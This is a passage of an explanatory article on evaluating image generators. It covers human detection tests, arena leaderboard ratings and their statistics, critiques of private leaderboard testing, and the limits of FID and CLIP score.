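| StyleGAN faces, 1,024 pixels wide | Zhou and colleagues | 71.6% | 26.8% | 1.19 |
| Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion | Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 26% | 1.35 |
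| Microsoft's quiz | Roca and colleagues | 63% | about 40% | about 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 |
| LTX 2.3 video clips | *DF26* | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.04 |

The generator's age doesn't reliably predict the order here. The tests also differ in their pictures, viewers and image sizes.

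### What else affects the score

Hand-picking images strongly affects how accurately people identify them. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult Midjourney pictures, and his 165 users were 54% accurate. His result shows what a determined person can get out of a generator, which is relevant to fraud, but it is weak evidence of how convincing the generator's usual output is.

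Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of hand-picking pictures. They had selected their 450 generated pictures from more than 3,000. For 39 of them, they later ran the same prompt at least 11 more times and kept every result. The hand-picked pictures were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the 482 new ones. The difference in recognition rate averaged 31 percentage points for pictures that participants had originally recognised 30% to 50% of the time, but 4 points for those recognised more than 80% of the time. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because a picture that fooled unusually many people was probably a lucky result, and running the prompt again will usually produce a less convincing one.

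Small image size can hide faults as well. People's error rate for StyleGAN was 50.7% on the 64-pixel faces but 27.6% on faces 1,024 pixels wide, although the two tests also used different collections of photographs. Heavy compression also removes fine detail. It can reveal which images are real if the photographs come from the web with compression marks and the generated images come straight from the model. A fair test should resize and compress both sets in the same way.

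Fine detail matters because generated texture can be wrong even when the objects look right. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures this automatically. It uses a network that had already learned to tell real textures from synthetic ones, with an added part trained to find patches of photographs that a program had blurred, filtered or made noisy. The training treated natural blur, such as an out-of-focus background, as real texture. TRIG compares the network's features for a set of generated images with those for a set of photographs.

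Images from the generator RAR-XXL were as close to the reference photographs as a second set of photographs was, as measured by FID. Measured by TRIG, they were about nine times as far away as the second set. Xu and colleagues report that TRIG agrees more closely with human ratings of realness than older measures do, so viewers seem to notice some of these differences, though a program can also measure differences that nobody sees. The models in this comparison generate images by category, not from prompts.

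The choice of photographs affects the score too. The three pictures that Microsoft's players got wrong most often were all real. The worst was a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, with strange light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. Only 12.6% of answers for it were right. A test with many pictures like this would lower people's scores even if the generator stayed the same.

Viewers' answers also change during a test. Kamali and colleagues found that participants at first answered "fake" 63% of the time, but this tendency shrank after a few pictures. (For the first months the site did not show equal numbers of real and generated pictures, so some of those answers may reflect the mix.) Pavão saw little improvement when people repeated his test, but teaching them what to look for can help a lot. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*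 that researchers at the Australian National University trained people to use six facial features, and the trainees' accuracy at recognising generated faces nearly doubled. Some came close to perfect accuracy, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*.

Everyday experience seems to help as well. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), people who had seen and made more generated images tended to be better at recognising them. Participants often gave their "general impression" as the main reason for an answer, so they did not always rely on a visible fault. The same pictures may fool fewer people as viewers become more familiar with the generator that made them.

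### Passing for real and looking more real

A detection test, which measures how often generated pictures deceive people, can give a different result from a side-by-side comparison, which measures preference, even if raters are asked about realism in both. Small faults are easier to notice when a photograph is beside the generated picture. Raters preferred Imagen's pictures to photographs 39.5% of the time, so they chose the photograph in 60.5% of pairs. Under the standard model behind d′, those raters would classify only about 57% of single pictures correctly, and about 43% of Imagen's pictures would have passed for real on their own.

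A generated picture can also win a comparison because the photograph looks odd. The Afghanistan photograph would probably lose to many generated pictures if raters had to choose which "looks more real". If the question is about quality, a rater may immediately recognise a Midjourney picture by its polish and still prefer it.

People can mistake generated pictures for photographs even when the two are distinguishable. Suppose viewers call every generated picture real and every photograph generated. Their accuracy is zero, but they have separated the two groups perfectly, so with a little feedback they could get every answer right. A HYPE score far above 50% would therefore show that a model fools people who have the wrong idea of what to look for, and training those people might quickly remove the model's advantage.

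Everypixel, which offers image models on its own platform, compared three of them with photographs in August 2026. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, reported that 13 production professionals made 863 blind comparisons across 48 commercial scenes. GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but that ranking also counted how each did against the other two models, Qwen Image 2 and FLUX.2 Klein. When raters compared GPT Image 2 directly with photographs on photographic plausibility, they preferred the photographs 51.7% of the time, which was not statistically different from an even split.

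If the 863 comparisons were spread evenly over the six possible pairings, each pairing would have about 144, with a margin of error of around 8 percentage points, so a modest advantage for either side could easily go unnoticed. In a separate test that May, Everypixel's evaluators listed images containing text among GPT Image 2's strengths, so garbled writing is probably a less useful clue that an image is generated than it was in 2024. The professionals weren't asked in either test whether a single picture was a photograph, and they might have recognised many of the generated ones.

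## Public voting and arena ratings

Arena is a website where anyone can vote on the output of AI models. By 3 June 2026, it had collected 5,367,560 votes on 66 image models (Arena, 2026), far more than Everypixel's 863 comparisons.

The site, formerly called LMArena, began by comparing chatbots. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on the risks of privately run evaluations, describes how a user writes a prompt, sees the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and picks the better one. The image board works the same way with pictures. The site combines the votes into an arena rating for each model.

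The other well-known leaderboard belongs to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It started in 2024 with public votes, more than 45,000 at launch, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. But under the company's current *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only evaluators it has screened can vote, and they judge pictures made from the company's own prompts.

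Those prompts are all in English, and the company replaces some of them every month. Each combines one of ten uses, such as advertising or interface design, with one of nine capabilities, such as text rendering, physics or human anatomy. Every use and capability counts equally towards the overall rating. Each model makes one picture per prompt at its default settings. Evaluators must look at both pictures for a minimum time, and they get short hints about what the prompt is meant to test.

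Arena's mix of prompts depends on what visitors choose to type, while Artificial Analysis bases its mix on what it thinks people need, informed by samples of real prompts.

### From votes to a rating

Counting wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Both sites instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every image model a rating, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

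$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is A's rating minus B's. If the gap is 30 points, $10^{-30/400}$ is 0.84, and A should get 1/1.84, or about 54% of the votes. A gap of 100 points means about 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Chess ratings use the same scale, so the sites often call these numbers Elo scores. OpenAI used the same formula in the automatic substitute for human raters that it built when tuning DALL-E 2, but one point on that scale equals about 174 points on this one.

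A program finds the ratings by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A gets 64 of 100 votes against model B, and B gets 64 of 100 against model C. Ratings of 1,100, 1,000 and 900 fit these results and imply that A would beat C in 76% of votes, even if A and C had never been compared directly.

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. Each site therefore has to fix its own scale. Artificial Analysis does this by setting FLUX.2 [dev] at exactly 1,000. A rating of 1,200 on one site can't be compared directly with a rating of 1,200 on the other.

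Arena ratings can compare models released years apart. A version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* that includes models released up to September 2026 rates DALL-E 2 at 542 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at 1,195. Under the rating formula, DALL-E 2 would win about one in 44 votes against the newer model.

### How certain a rating is

Each rating has a 95% confidence interval, whose width depends mostly on the number of votes. Between two evenly matched models, one extra rating point changes the expected share of votes by about 0.14 percentage points. With $n$ votes, the margin of error on that share is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, so the margin on the rating is roughly $680/\sqrt{n}$ points. A new model has few votes, so its interval is wide at first. On Arena's June board, a model from Reve had 3,455 votes and a reported margin of ±11 points, close to the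 ±12 that this formula gives.

The rule fails for models with very many votes. One Google model had 782,746 votes, which should give a margin of less than one point, but its reported margin was ±3. This is probably because a model's rating also depends on its opponents' ratings, which are uncertain too. Artificial Analysis includes that uncertainty in its intervals and shows newly added models more often so that their intervals narrow sooner.

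Neither precaution accounts for correlated votes. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its intervals may be "slightly narrow" because they treat every vote as independent. Its evaluators can judge the same picture for the same prompt many times, so the problem with DrawBench's 25 raters per prompt also applies here, though the site's larger set of prompts should reduce it.

Early ratings can also move by more than their intervals suggest. On 16 December 2025 an OpenAI model led LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) with 1,264 ± 7 after 8,871 votes. By June 2026 what appears to be the same model had 117,560 votes and a rating of 1,242 ± 4. (Both lists name the makers but not the models, so the match is a guess from the vote counts.)

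The lead of its successor, GPT Image 2, shrank much more. In late April 2026, Duke University's *a new top banana* (2026) put that lead at over 240 points, the largest in the board's history. By 3 June, OpenAI's best model was only 104 points ahead of Reve's and 115 ahead of Google's. The April figure may have been an early estimate that later votes corrected. New competition doesn't seem to explain the drop, because Google's model already had more votes than the leader and was probably not new. Arena leads are best quoted with a date, since they can change this much within weeks.

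### The boards in late 2026

The table shows two sets of ratings. The first comes from Arena's board of 29 November 2026, which gives no uncertainty intervals, and covers only prompts in the art category, with 953,510 votes on 88 models. The second comes from the overall Artificial Analysis board, with models up to September. Because the scales differ, the results are best compared by how far each model trailed GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, which led both boards.

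| Model | Maker | Arena, art prompts | Points behind | Artificial Analysis | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,422 | – | 1,195 ± 9 | – |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,418 | 4 | not listed | |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 1,391 | 31 | 1,189 ± 9 | 6 |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | Microsoft | 1,376 | 46 | not listed | |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1,375 | 47 | 1,171 ± 9 | 24 |
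| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | OpenAI | 1,372 | 50 | not listed | |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1,333 | 89 | 1,148 ± 10 | 47 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1,331 | 91 | 1,153 ± 11 | 42 |
| Seedream 5.5 | ByteDance | 1,307 | 115 | not listed | |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | Microsoft | 1,276 | 146 | 1,103 ± 8 | 92 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1,258 | 164 | 1,079 ± 8 | 116 |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1,253 | 169 | 1,112 ± 10 | 83 |

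The top two models on Arena are four points apart, which means the leader would be expected to win about 50.6% of votes between them. Margins of error on Arena's June board ranged from 3 to 11 points, so this is probably a tie. Seedream 5.5 ranked 11th on Arena's overall board for the same week with 1,296 points, according to IT之家, and ninth in the art category with 1,307.

Both boards have the same leader and roughly the same order below it. They differ most on Muse Image. On Arena's art prompts, it was 169 points behind the leader, so the leader would win 73% of votes between them. On Artificial Analysis, it was 83 points behind, so the leader would win 62%. Muse Image was also 33 points ahead of Seedream 5.0 Pro on Artificial Analysis, more than sampling error would easily explain, but five points behind it on Arena.

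Some of these differences must come from comparing art prompts with a broader mix. The two sites may also be testing the same model at different settings, because many models let the user pay for higher quality. Artificial Analysis ran GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at its "max" setting, which costs about $0.21 per picture. Arena lists the model at $0.04, so it probably used a cheaper setting. For GPT Image 2, the sites list different settings, "medium" on Arena and "high" on Artificial Analysis.

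The sites also differ on how much a model has improved. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced on 10 August that the new model scored 79 points higher than MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena, enough to win 61% of votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis, the gain was 45 points, enough to win 56% of votes.

Models on the same site can change order when the rating procedure changes. Around June 2026, when Artificial Analysis still used public votes, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 were tied at 1,265. On the later board, which used screened evaluators, HiDream's model was 85 points behind GPT Image 1.5. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image went from 35 points behind GPT Image 1.5 to 112 behind, while Google's Nano Banana 2 went from 10 points behind to 19 ahead. HiDream's model was new in June, so its first rating may have been partly luck. But three shifts among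 five leading models suggest that the public and the screened evaluators had different preferences or judged different kinds of prompt.

### One number for several qualities

An arena vote records which picture a voter preferred, but not why. The voter may have chosen it because it looks real, shows the number of dogs the prompt asked for or has pleasant colours. Two models can therefore reach the same rating with different strengths, and a model's rating can rise because its pictures become more attractive, even if it follows prompts no better than before.

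Category leaderboards help only partly in judging photorealism. Arena has one for photorealistic and cinematic prompts. On 9 April 2026, a Google model led it with a score of 1,266 ± 8, followed by two more Google models and one from OpenAI, whose scores of 1,243 to 1,248 were too close to separate. But the category only selects prompts, and voters still answer the same question, so a glossy portrait can beat a more convincing snapshot.

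The hints on Artificial Analysis probably make its evaluators check more carefully than a casual visitor to Arena would. The evaluators still give a single verdict however many details the prompt contains, rather than judging each detail separately as they would with a checklist.

A low rating doesn't necessarily make a model a bad choice either. Rebules recommends FLUX.2 Klein for trying out ideas quickly and GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work. On Artificial Analysis, the larger Klein model is rated 230 points below GPT Image 2 and would lose about 79% of votes against it, but that may not matter to someone who wants many rough sketches quickly. Both sites list prices, and Artificial Analysis also measures speed, but neither price nor speed is part of the rating.

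The choice of prompts also affects the rating. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers can end up fitting their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on a public leaderboard. If visitors mostly ask for fantasy portraits, a model that draws them well will rate highly even if it draws floor plans badly.

Artificial Analysis avoids that bias, but its method for retiring prompts may introduce another. For each vote, the company labels the model with the higher overall rating the favourite. If favourites win on a prompt no more often than chance, it flags the prompt for retirement. This removes prompts that are too easy to separate the models. It can also remove prompts that test an unusual skill which some highly rated models have and others lack, because favourites would win about half the time on those prompts. Over many months, this could make the existing ranking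 look firmer than it is.

### When preferences go round in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one rating per image model is enough to predict every match, but this fails when voters' preferences form a cycle. For example, three equal groups of voters might rank three models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of voters would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts an even split in every match, although the actual split is always two to one.

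The ratings then also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose C's maker adds two more models that voters treat exactly like C, and every pair of models gets the same number of votes. B usually beats all three of these models, and A usually loses to them. Fitting the formula to these votes puts B 94 points above A, which implies that B would win 63% of votes between them. But voters' preferences between A and B haven't changed, so A still wins 67% of those votes.

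This case is invented, and real preferences are unlikely to be so neatly circular. But a milder version is plausible because voters' tastes and models' strengths vary. Large companies also list several related models; OpenAI alone had five of the top six places on Arena's art board. For a choice between two models, the share of votes each received in direct comparisons with the other is better evidence than their ratings, provided there were enough of those votes.

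### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena. In August 2026, an image model called "mona-lisa-1" appeared there, and users found a watermark linked to OpenAI in its pictures and guessed that it was an early version of GPT Image 2.5, according to ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026). This is a weakness in anonymous voting, since anyone who can read the watermark can tell whose picture it is before choosing.

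The main criticism of such testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which studied Chatbot Arena's board for text models, not the image board. It found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also tested several private versions on the real site and found that this raised the best score there too, even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

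LMArena, as the site was then called, rejected the criticism in a public reply. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it listed scores only for models that developers later released. It also called the simulation flawed for treating real differences between models as luck.

If a company enters ten identical models, each with a margin of error of ±11 points, the luckiest will score about nine points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would require either very few votes or versions that really differ. If the versions differ, voters really do prefer the winner, and its rating is not false. New votes after release would also shrink any advantage due to luck.

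The reply is less convincing about fairness. A company that can test ten versions has an advantage over one that tests a single version, because it learns what voters like and can choose accordingly. The version it chooses may win the most votes without being the best at following prompts. Nobody has shown how large this effect is on the image board, but "mona-lisa-1" suggests that the opportunity exists there.

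### Advantages over a fixed suite

Developers can't train in advance on prompts that visitors have yet to write, as they can on the public prompts of a fixed suite. They can still train for the public categories in Artificial Analysis's rotating prompt set, so its claim that such a set "cannot be overfit" goes too far. They can also train their models on people's votes. But either kind of training has to improve pictures for a wide range of requests, which is harder than memorising a list and more useful to customers.

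Arena ratings have no maximum, so a better model can overtake the current leader by beating it more than half the time. On COCO captions, by contrast, Imagen scored almost as high for alignment as real photographs, which left better models little room to score higher. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the top rating on Arena's overall board rose from 1,264 to 1,384, while a Google model with several hundred thousand votes stayed within a few points of 1,155.

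Having more voters also makes the ratings less sensitive to any one person. Only 25 people decided each category in the DrawBench study, but with millions of public votes, one careless or eccentric voter has little effect. Visitors to an AI comparison site still don't represent everyone who uses image models, and collecting more votes from the same kind of visitor won't fix this.

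## FID and CLIP score, the automatic measures of 2022

Collecting votes takes time, and a team training an image model may want to compare dozens of versions and settings before release. In 2022, developers made these comparisons with two scores that a program can compute without raters, FID for fidelity and CLIP score for alignment. They also published FID as evidence that one model was better than another.

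### How FID works

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, so it can't rate a single image. Every image first goes through Inception-v3, an older network that classifies photographs. FID uses 2,048 numbers, called features, from a late layer of the network rather than its classification, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains.

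The program then summarises each set in two ways. It takes the average of every feature, and it computes the covariance, a table of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. These two summaries completely describe a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. FID is a distance between the two Gaussians, and *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) gives it as

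$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for the real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

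The second term makes FID sensitive to diversity. If the real images have a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the generated images have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the score doesn't show whether they are too alike or too varied.

The method also assumes that the features follow a bell curve, or at least that only their mean and covariance matter. Suppose half the generated images have a feature value of −1 and the other half have +1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so their measured distance from a standard bell curve is 0. But the bell curve is highest at 0, where this set has no images. If the feature were brightness, a model that drew only very dark and very bright pictures could get a perfect score against photographs that were mostly in between.

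### The COCO results

For the standard test, developers drew 30,000 captions at random from COCO's validation set, generated an image for each, and compared these images with all the validation photographs. The table gives the scores behind the claims of 2022. It includes two smaller systems, *LAFITE* (2021) and *Make-A-Scene* (2022), because their developers tested them with and without COCO in the training data.

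| Model | FID without training on COCO | FID after training on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 26.94 | 8.12 |
| DALL-E, according to the Imagen paper | 17.89 | |
| GLIDE | 12.24 | |
| Make-A-Scene | 11.84 | 7.55 |
| DALL-E 2 | 10.39 | |
| XMC-GAN | | 9.33 |
| Imagen | 7.27 | |

Saharia and colleagues emphasised that Imagen had the best score without training on COCO. For comparison, *Make-A-Scene* measured the distance between COCO's training and validation photographs as 2.47, and called this a loose practical lower bound.

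These scores measure how closely a set of images resembles COCO, and realism is only part of that resemblance. Training on COCO cut LAFITE's FID by more than two thirds and Make-A-Scene's by more than a third. A model trained on COCO can learn the dataset's usual subjects, framing and style, so its images may score better without looking more realistic.

XMC-GAN, for example, has a better FID than GLIDE, although Nichol and colleagues judged GLIDE's pictures more realistic in side-by-side comparisons. They were assessing their own model, but *CogView2* (2022) reports a similar conflict within one system. Further training on COCO improved the model's FID from 24.0 to 17.5, but human ratings of its pictures got worse. The pictures had taken on COCO's style but matched their captions less accurately.

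Researchers still report FID. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports an FID of 18.74 for the larger of its two models, and argues that the test favours models trained on data that resembles COCO. Most of its training captions came from a set that averaged 100 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 17 for COCO's, and some of its training images were artistic rather than photographic. The argument helps excuse the model's middling score, but the large gains other models made by training on COCO itself suggest it is right.

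### Two scores for DALL-E

The Imagen paper lists DALL-E's FID as 17.89, but the GLIDE and DALL-E 2 papers both put it at about 28. In the original DALL-E paper, Ramesh and colleagues plotted FID only as a curve, but they described DALL-E's score as within two points of the best earlier model. That description is hard to reconcile with 17.89, which would have put DALL-E clearly ahead of all three models they compared it with, at least by the scores usually quoted for those models (35.49, 32.64 and 21.42).

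A copying error probably explains the discrepancy. *LAFITE* lists an FID of 27.50 and an Inception Score of 17.90 for DALL-E on COCO, and *CogView2* gives the same two figures, rounded. The Inception Score is an older measure, calculated only from the generated images, and a higher score is better. Imagen's 17.89 is almost identical to the Inception Score, so somebody may have copied it from the wrong column. No source confirms this, but the DALL-E and DALL-E 2 papers have the same lead author, which is another reason to trust the higher figure.

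*Make-A-Scene* reports a third figure, 34.60. Its developers trained their own version of DALL-E, with 4 billion parameters instead of 12 billion, and didn't select the best of several pictures. The original DALL-E's FID improved as its developers chose from more candidates, up to about 32 per caption.

The error, if it is one, made DALL-E look better than it was, so it didn't help Imagen. But readers of the Imagen paper would think FID fell by about 11 points between DALL-E and Imagen, when the drop was closer to 21.

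### Sample size and resizing

Two sets of photographs from the same source should have an FID of 0, but the measured value is always higher. If each set has $n$ images, the squared difference between their averages for one feature will be about $2\sigma^2/n$ by chance alone, where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance. FID adds up 2,048 of these errors, which can't cancel out because they are squares. The covariance adds more error, since it has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate.

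FID depends heavily on the number of images used. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared real images with other real images from the same collection, and the FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set but 1.99 with 25,000. A model tested on 2,000 images could therefore look far worse than the same model tested on 25,000. When Nichol and colleagues removed 21% of the reference photographs, GLIDE's FID rose from 12.24 to 12.89, and they thought the smaller reference set could explain most of the increase. Using the same number of images for every model only partly solves the problem, because the size of the error also depends on the model, according to earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues.

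Image processing also affects FID. Images usually need resizing before they enter Inception, and some resizing programs leave jagged edges that others smooth away. A viewer would hardly notice the difference, but it changes the features that Inception extracts. Compression has a similar effect. Careful researchers therefore describe the whole procedure. For example, *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024) reports the resizing method (Lanczos, to 256 by 256 pixels), the software that computes FID, and the number of real images (40,504).

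Blurring images before computing FID can greatly improve a model's score. DALL-E's developers blurred both the generated images and the photographs to see how much the detail lost in compression had hurt its score. With a slight blur, DALL-E went from just behind the best earlier model to about six points ahead. CogView, the predecessor of CogView2, improved from 27.1 to 13.9 when its developers blurred both sets somewhat more. Blurring is a reasonable way to find where a model's errors are, but these results also show that the ranking of models can depend on a processing step.

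Small differences in FID mean little, even with the same procedure. Xu and colleagues recomputed the FID of 12 published image generators and got values that differed from the original ones by up to 0.19. These tests used ImageNet rather than COCO, but Parti's lead over Imagen on COCO was only 0.04 (7.23 to 7.27).

### How CLIP score works

CLIP turns an image and a text into two embeddings, $v$ and $c$. CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

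$$\cos(c, v) = \frac{c \cdot v}{\|c\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Testers compute it for each generated image and its prompt, then take the average.

Some papers report values of around 0.28 and others around 0.76, mostly because they use different scales. Researchers originally designed *CLIPScore* (2021) to judge captions that a machine had written for an image, without needing a human caption for comparison. It multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and replaces negative values with 0:

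$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

CLIPScore can in theory reach 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025), but even good matches have cosines of only about 0.3. A CLIPScore of 0.76 corresponds to a cosine of 0.304, so it is only a little better than a plain CLIP score of 0.28. Nichol and colleagues used another scale, multiplying the similarity by a constant that CLIP learns in training.

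Even after conversion to the same scale, CLIP scores are not always comparable, because there are several versions of CLIP. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) used a small version called ViT-B/32, while *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation* used a much larger one trained by another group. The same image and prompt will generally get a different cosine from each.

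### What CLIP misses

CLIP learned by matching images with their captions. It can usually pick the right caption for a photograph of four dogs on a beach by recognising dogs and a beach, since few of the other captions will mention both. The training therefore does little to teach it to count exactly, which probably explains the weakness at counting that Saharia and colleagues noted.

CLIP has similar trouble matching attributes to objects. In training, it rarely has to distinguish a caption with a red cube and a blue cube from one with the colours swapped, so it can do well by detecting red, blue and cubes. When Ramesh and colleagues had DALL-E 2 recreate pictures from CLIP embeddings, relative sizes could come out wrong as well as colours. If the embedding doesn't record which cube is red, a score based on it can't show whether the picture has the colours right.

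Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. Ramesh and colleagues discuss a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" stuck on it. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the correct variety of apple 0.02%. An image model could presumably raise its CLIP score by writing an object's name instead of drawing the object.

These faults matter most for prompts that separate good models from mediocre ones. CLIP score may work well enough for "a bowl of fruit", but if the prompt is "three green apples to the left of two red ones", a picture with the right fruit in the wrong numbers, colours and places could score almost as well as a correct one.

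### Plotting FID against CLIP score

A higher guidance weight usually improves CLIP score. FID also improves at first, but soon gets worse because the images and their features become less varied. GLIDE had its best FID at a weight of 1.5, and DALL-E 2 at 1.25.

This is why Saharia and colleagues plotted results across a range of weights. Their charts show CLIP score on the horizontal axis and FID on the vertical axis, with a curve for each model. If one model's curve lies below and to the right of another's, it has a better FID at any given CLIP score. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much alignment the user wants.

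Saharia and colleagues used these curves for most of their design decisions. Enlarging the text encoder moved the curve much more than enlarging the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. Dynamic thresholding, their fix for unnatural colours, helped most at high guidance weights. But the curves have the same limitations as the scores they plot, and on COCO they did not show the advantage of T5-XXL over CLIP's text encoder.

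The GLIDE study had already found a case where the plot of FID against CLIP score favored the wrong method. Nichol and colleagues compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which nudges the unfinished picture at each step of generation so that its CLIP embedding moves closer to the prompt's. CLIP guidance looked better on that plot because it could raise CLIP score much further. On two other plots, which left CLIP score out, classifier-free guidance was about as good or better.

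Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding pictures that exploited the scoring model's errors. They asked human raters to compare the methods and converted the results to ratings like those of an arena:

| Rating points gained over no guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 15 | 171 |
| Match to caption | 136 | 217 |

By the usual formula, classifier-free guidance would win about 71% of comparisons with CLIP guidance on photorealism and 62% on match to the caption. CLIP guidance did improve the match compared with no guidance, but by less than its CLIP score suggested. The CLIP model that guided the pictures was a special version trained on noisy images. The scores still rose too much, which suggests that scoring with a different version of CLIP doesn't remove the problem.

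The raters also preferred a guidance weight of 3.0 for GLIDE, twice the weight that gave the best FID, so choosing the weight by FID alone would have produced pictures that people liked less.

### How both scores compared with raters

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani and colleagues set both scores against their raters' five-point scores for COCO captions.

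| Pictures from | Fidelity, raters | FID (lower is better) | Alignment, raters | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| GLIDE, small public version | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | – | 4.78 | 0.76 |

CogView2 had the best FID of the four models, but raters ranked it third for fidelity and Stable Diffusion first. The researchers noticed irregular textures in CogView2's pictures that FID did not capture. The FID ranking matched the raters' ranking on three of the six pairs of models, the number expected by chance.

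One of those disagreements may not reflect a flaw in FID. GLIDE came last on FID but second with the raters. OpenAI had removed images of people from the training data of the public version, and in its own tests found no recognisable humans in that model's output. Many COCO images show people, so a model that can't draw them produces a different set of images. A rater who sees one image at a time can't notice that people are missing from the set. Otani and colleagues asked their raters about realism, whereas FID also depends on what the images show.

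CLIPScore did better than FID in this test. Of the six pairs among the four models, it ranked four in the same order as the raters, reversed one and tied one. But it scored LAFITE well above real photographs, and Stable Diffusion slightly above them, while raters thought the photographs matched their captions best. LAFITE probably scored high because its training rewarded images whose CLIP embeddings were close to the prompt's, which is very similar to what CLIPScore measures.

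Stable Diffusion's developers didn't train it to raise CLIP score in this way, so its result needs a different explanation. Otani and colleagues concluded that the score had saturated. CLIP doesn't rate real photographs as perfect matches for their captions, and a good model's pictures now fall within the same margin of error. Increases beyond that point are no longer evidence of better alignment.

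Four models are a small sample, and adding a fifth could easily change the number of agreements. The failure to rank real photographs first is stronger evidence, because there is little doubt that they belong there.

### Replacing the network or the distance

Researchers have tried to fix FID by changing the network that supplies the features, the distance between the two sets, or both. CMMD changes both. It uses CLIP embeddings of the images in place of Inception features, and a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To compute it, a program measures how similar pairs of images are within the real set, within the generated set and between the two:

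$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2E[k(x, y)]$$

$x$ and $x'$ are real images, $y$ and $y'$ are generated ones, $E$ is an average over pairs, and $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two embeddings grows. If the real and generated images come from the same distribution, the average similarity between the two sets equals the average similarity within each set, and the result is 0.

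MMD doesn't assume a bell curve. In the earlier example, half the values were −1, half were +1, and FID was 0. With the similarity $k = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the three averages are 0.568, 0.577 and 0.551, so the squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.577 − 1.101, or about 0.04. This result requires a suitable $k$. KID, an older alternative to FID, uses MMD with a simpler similarity that depends only on averages of products of up to three features, so it would still be 0 here.

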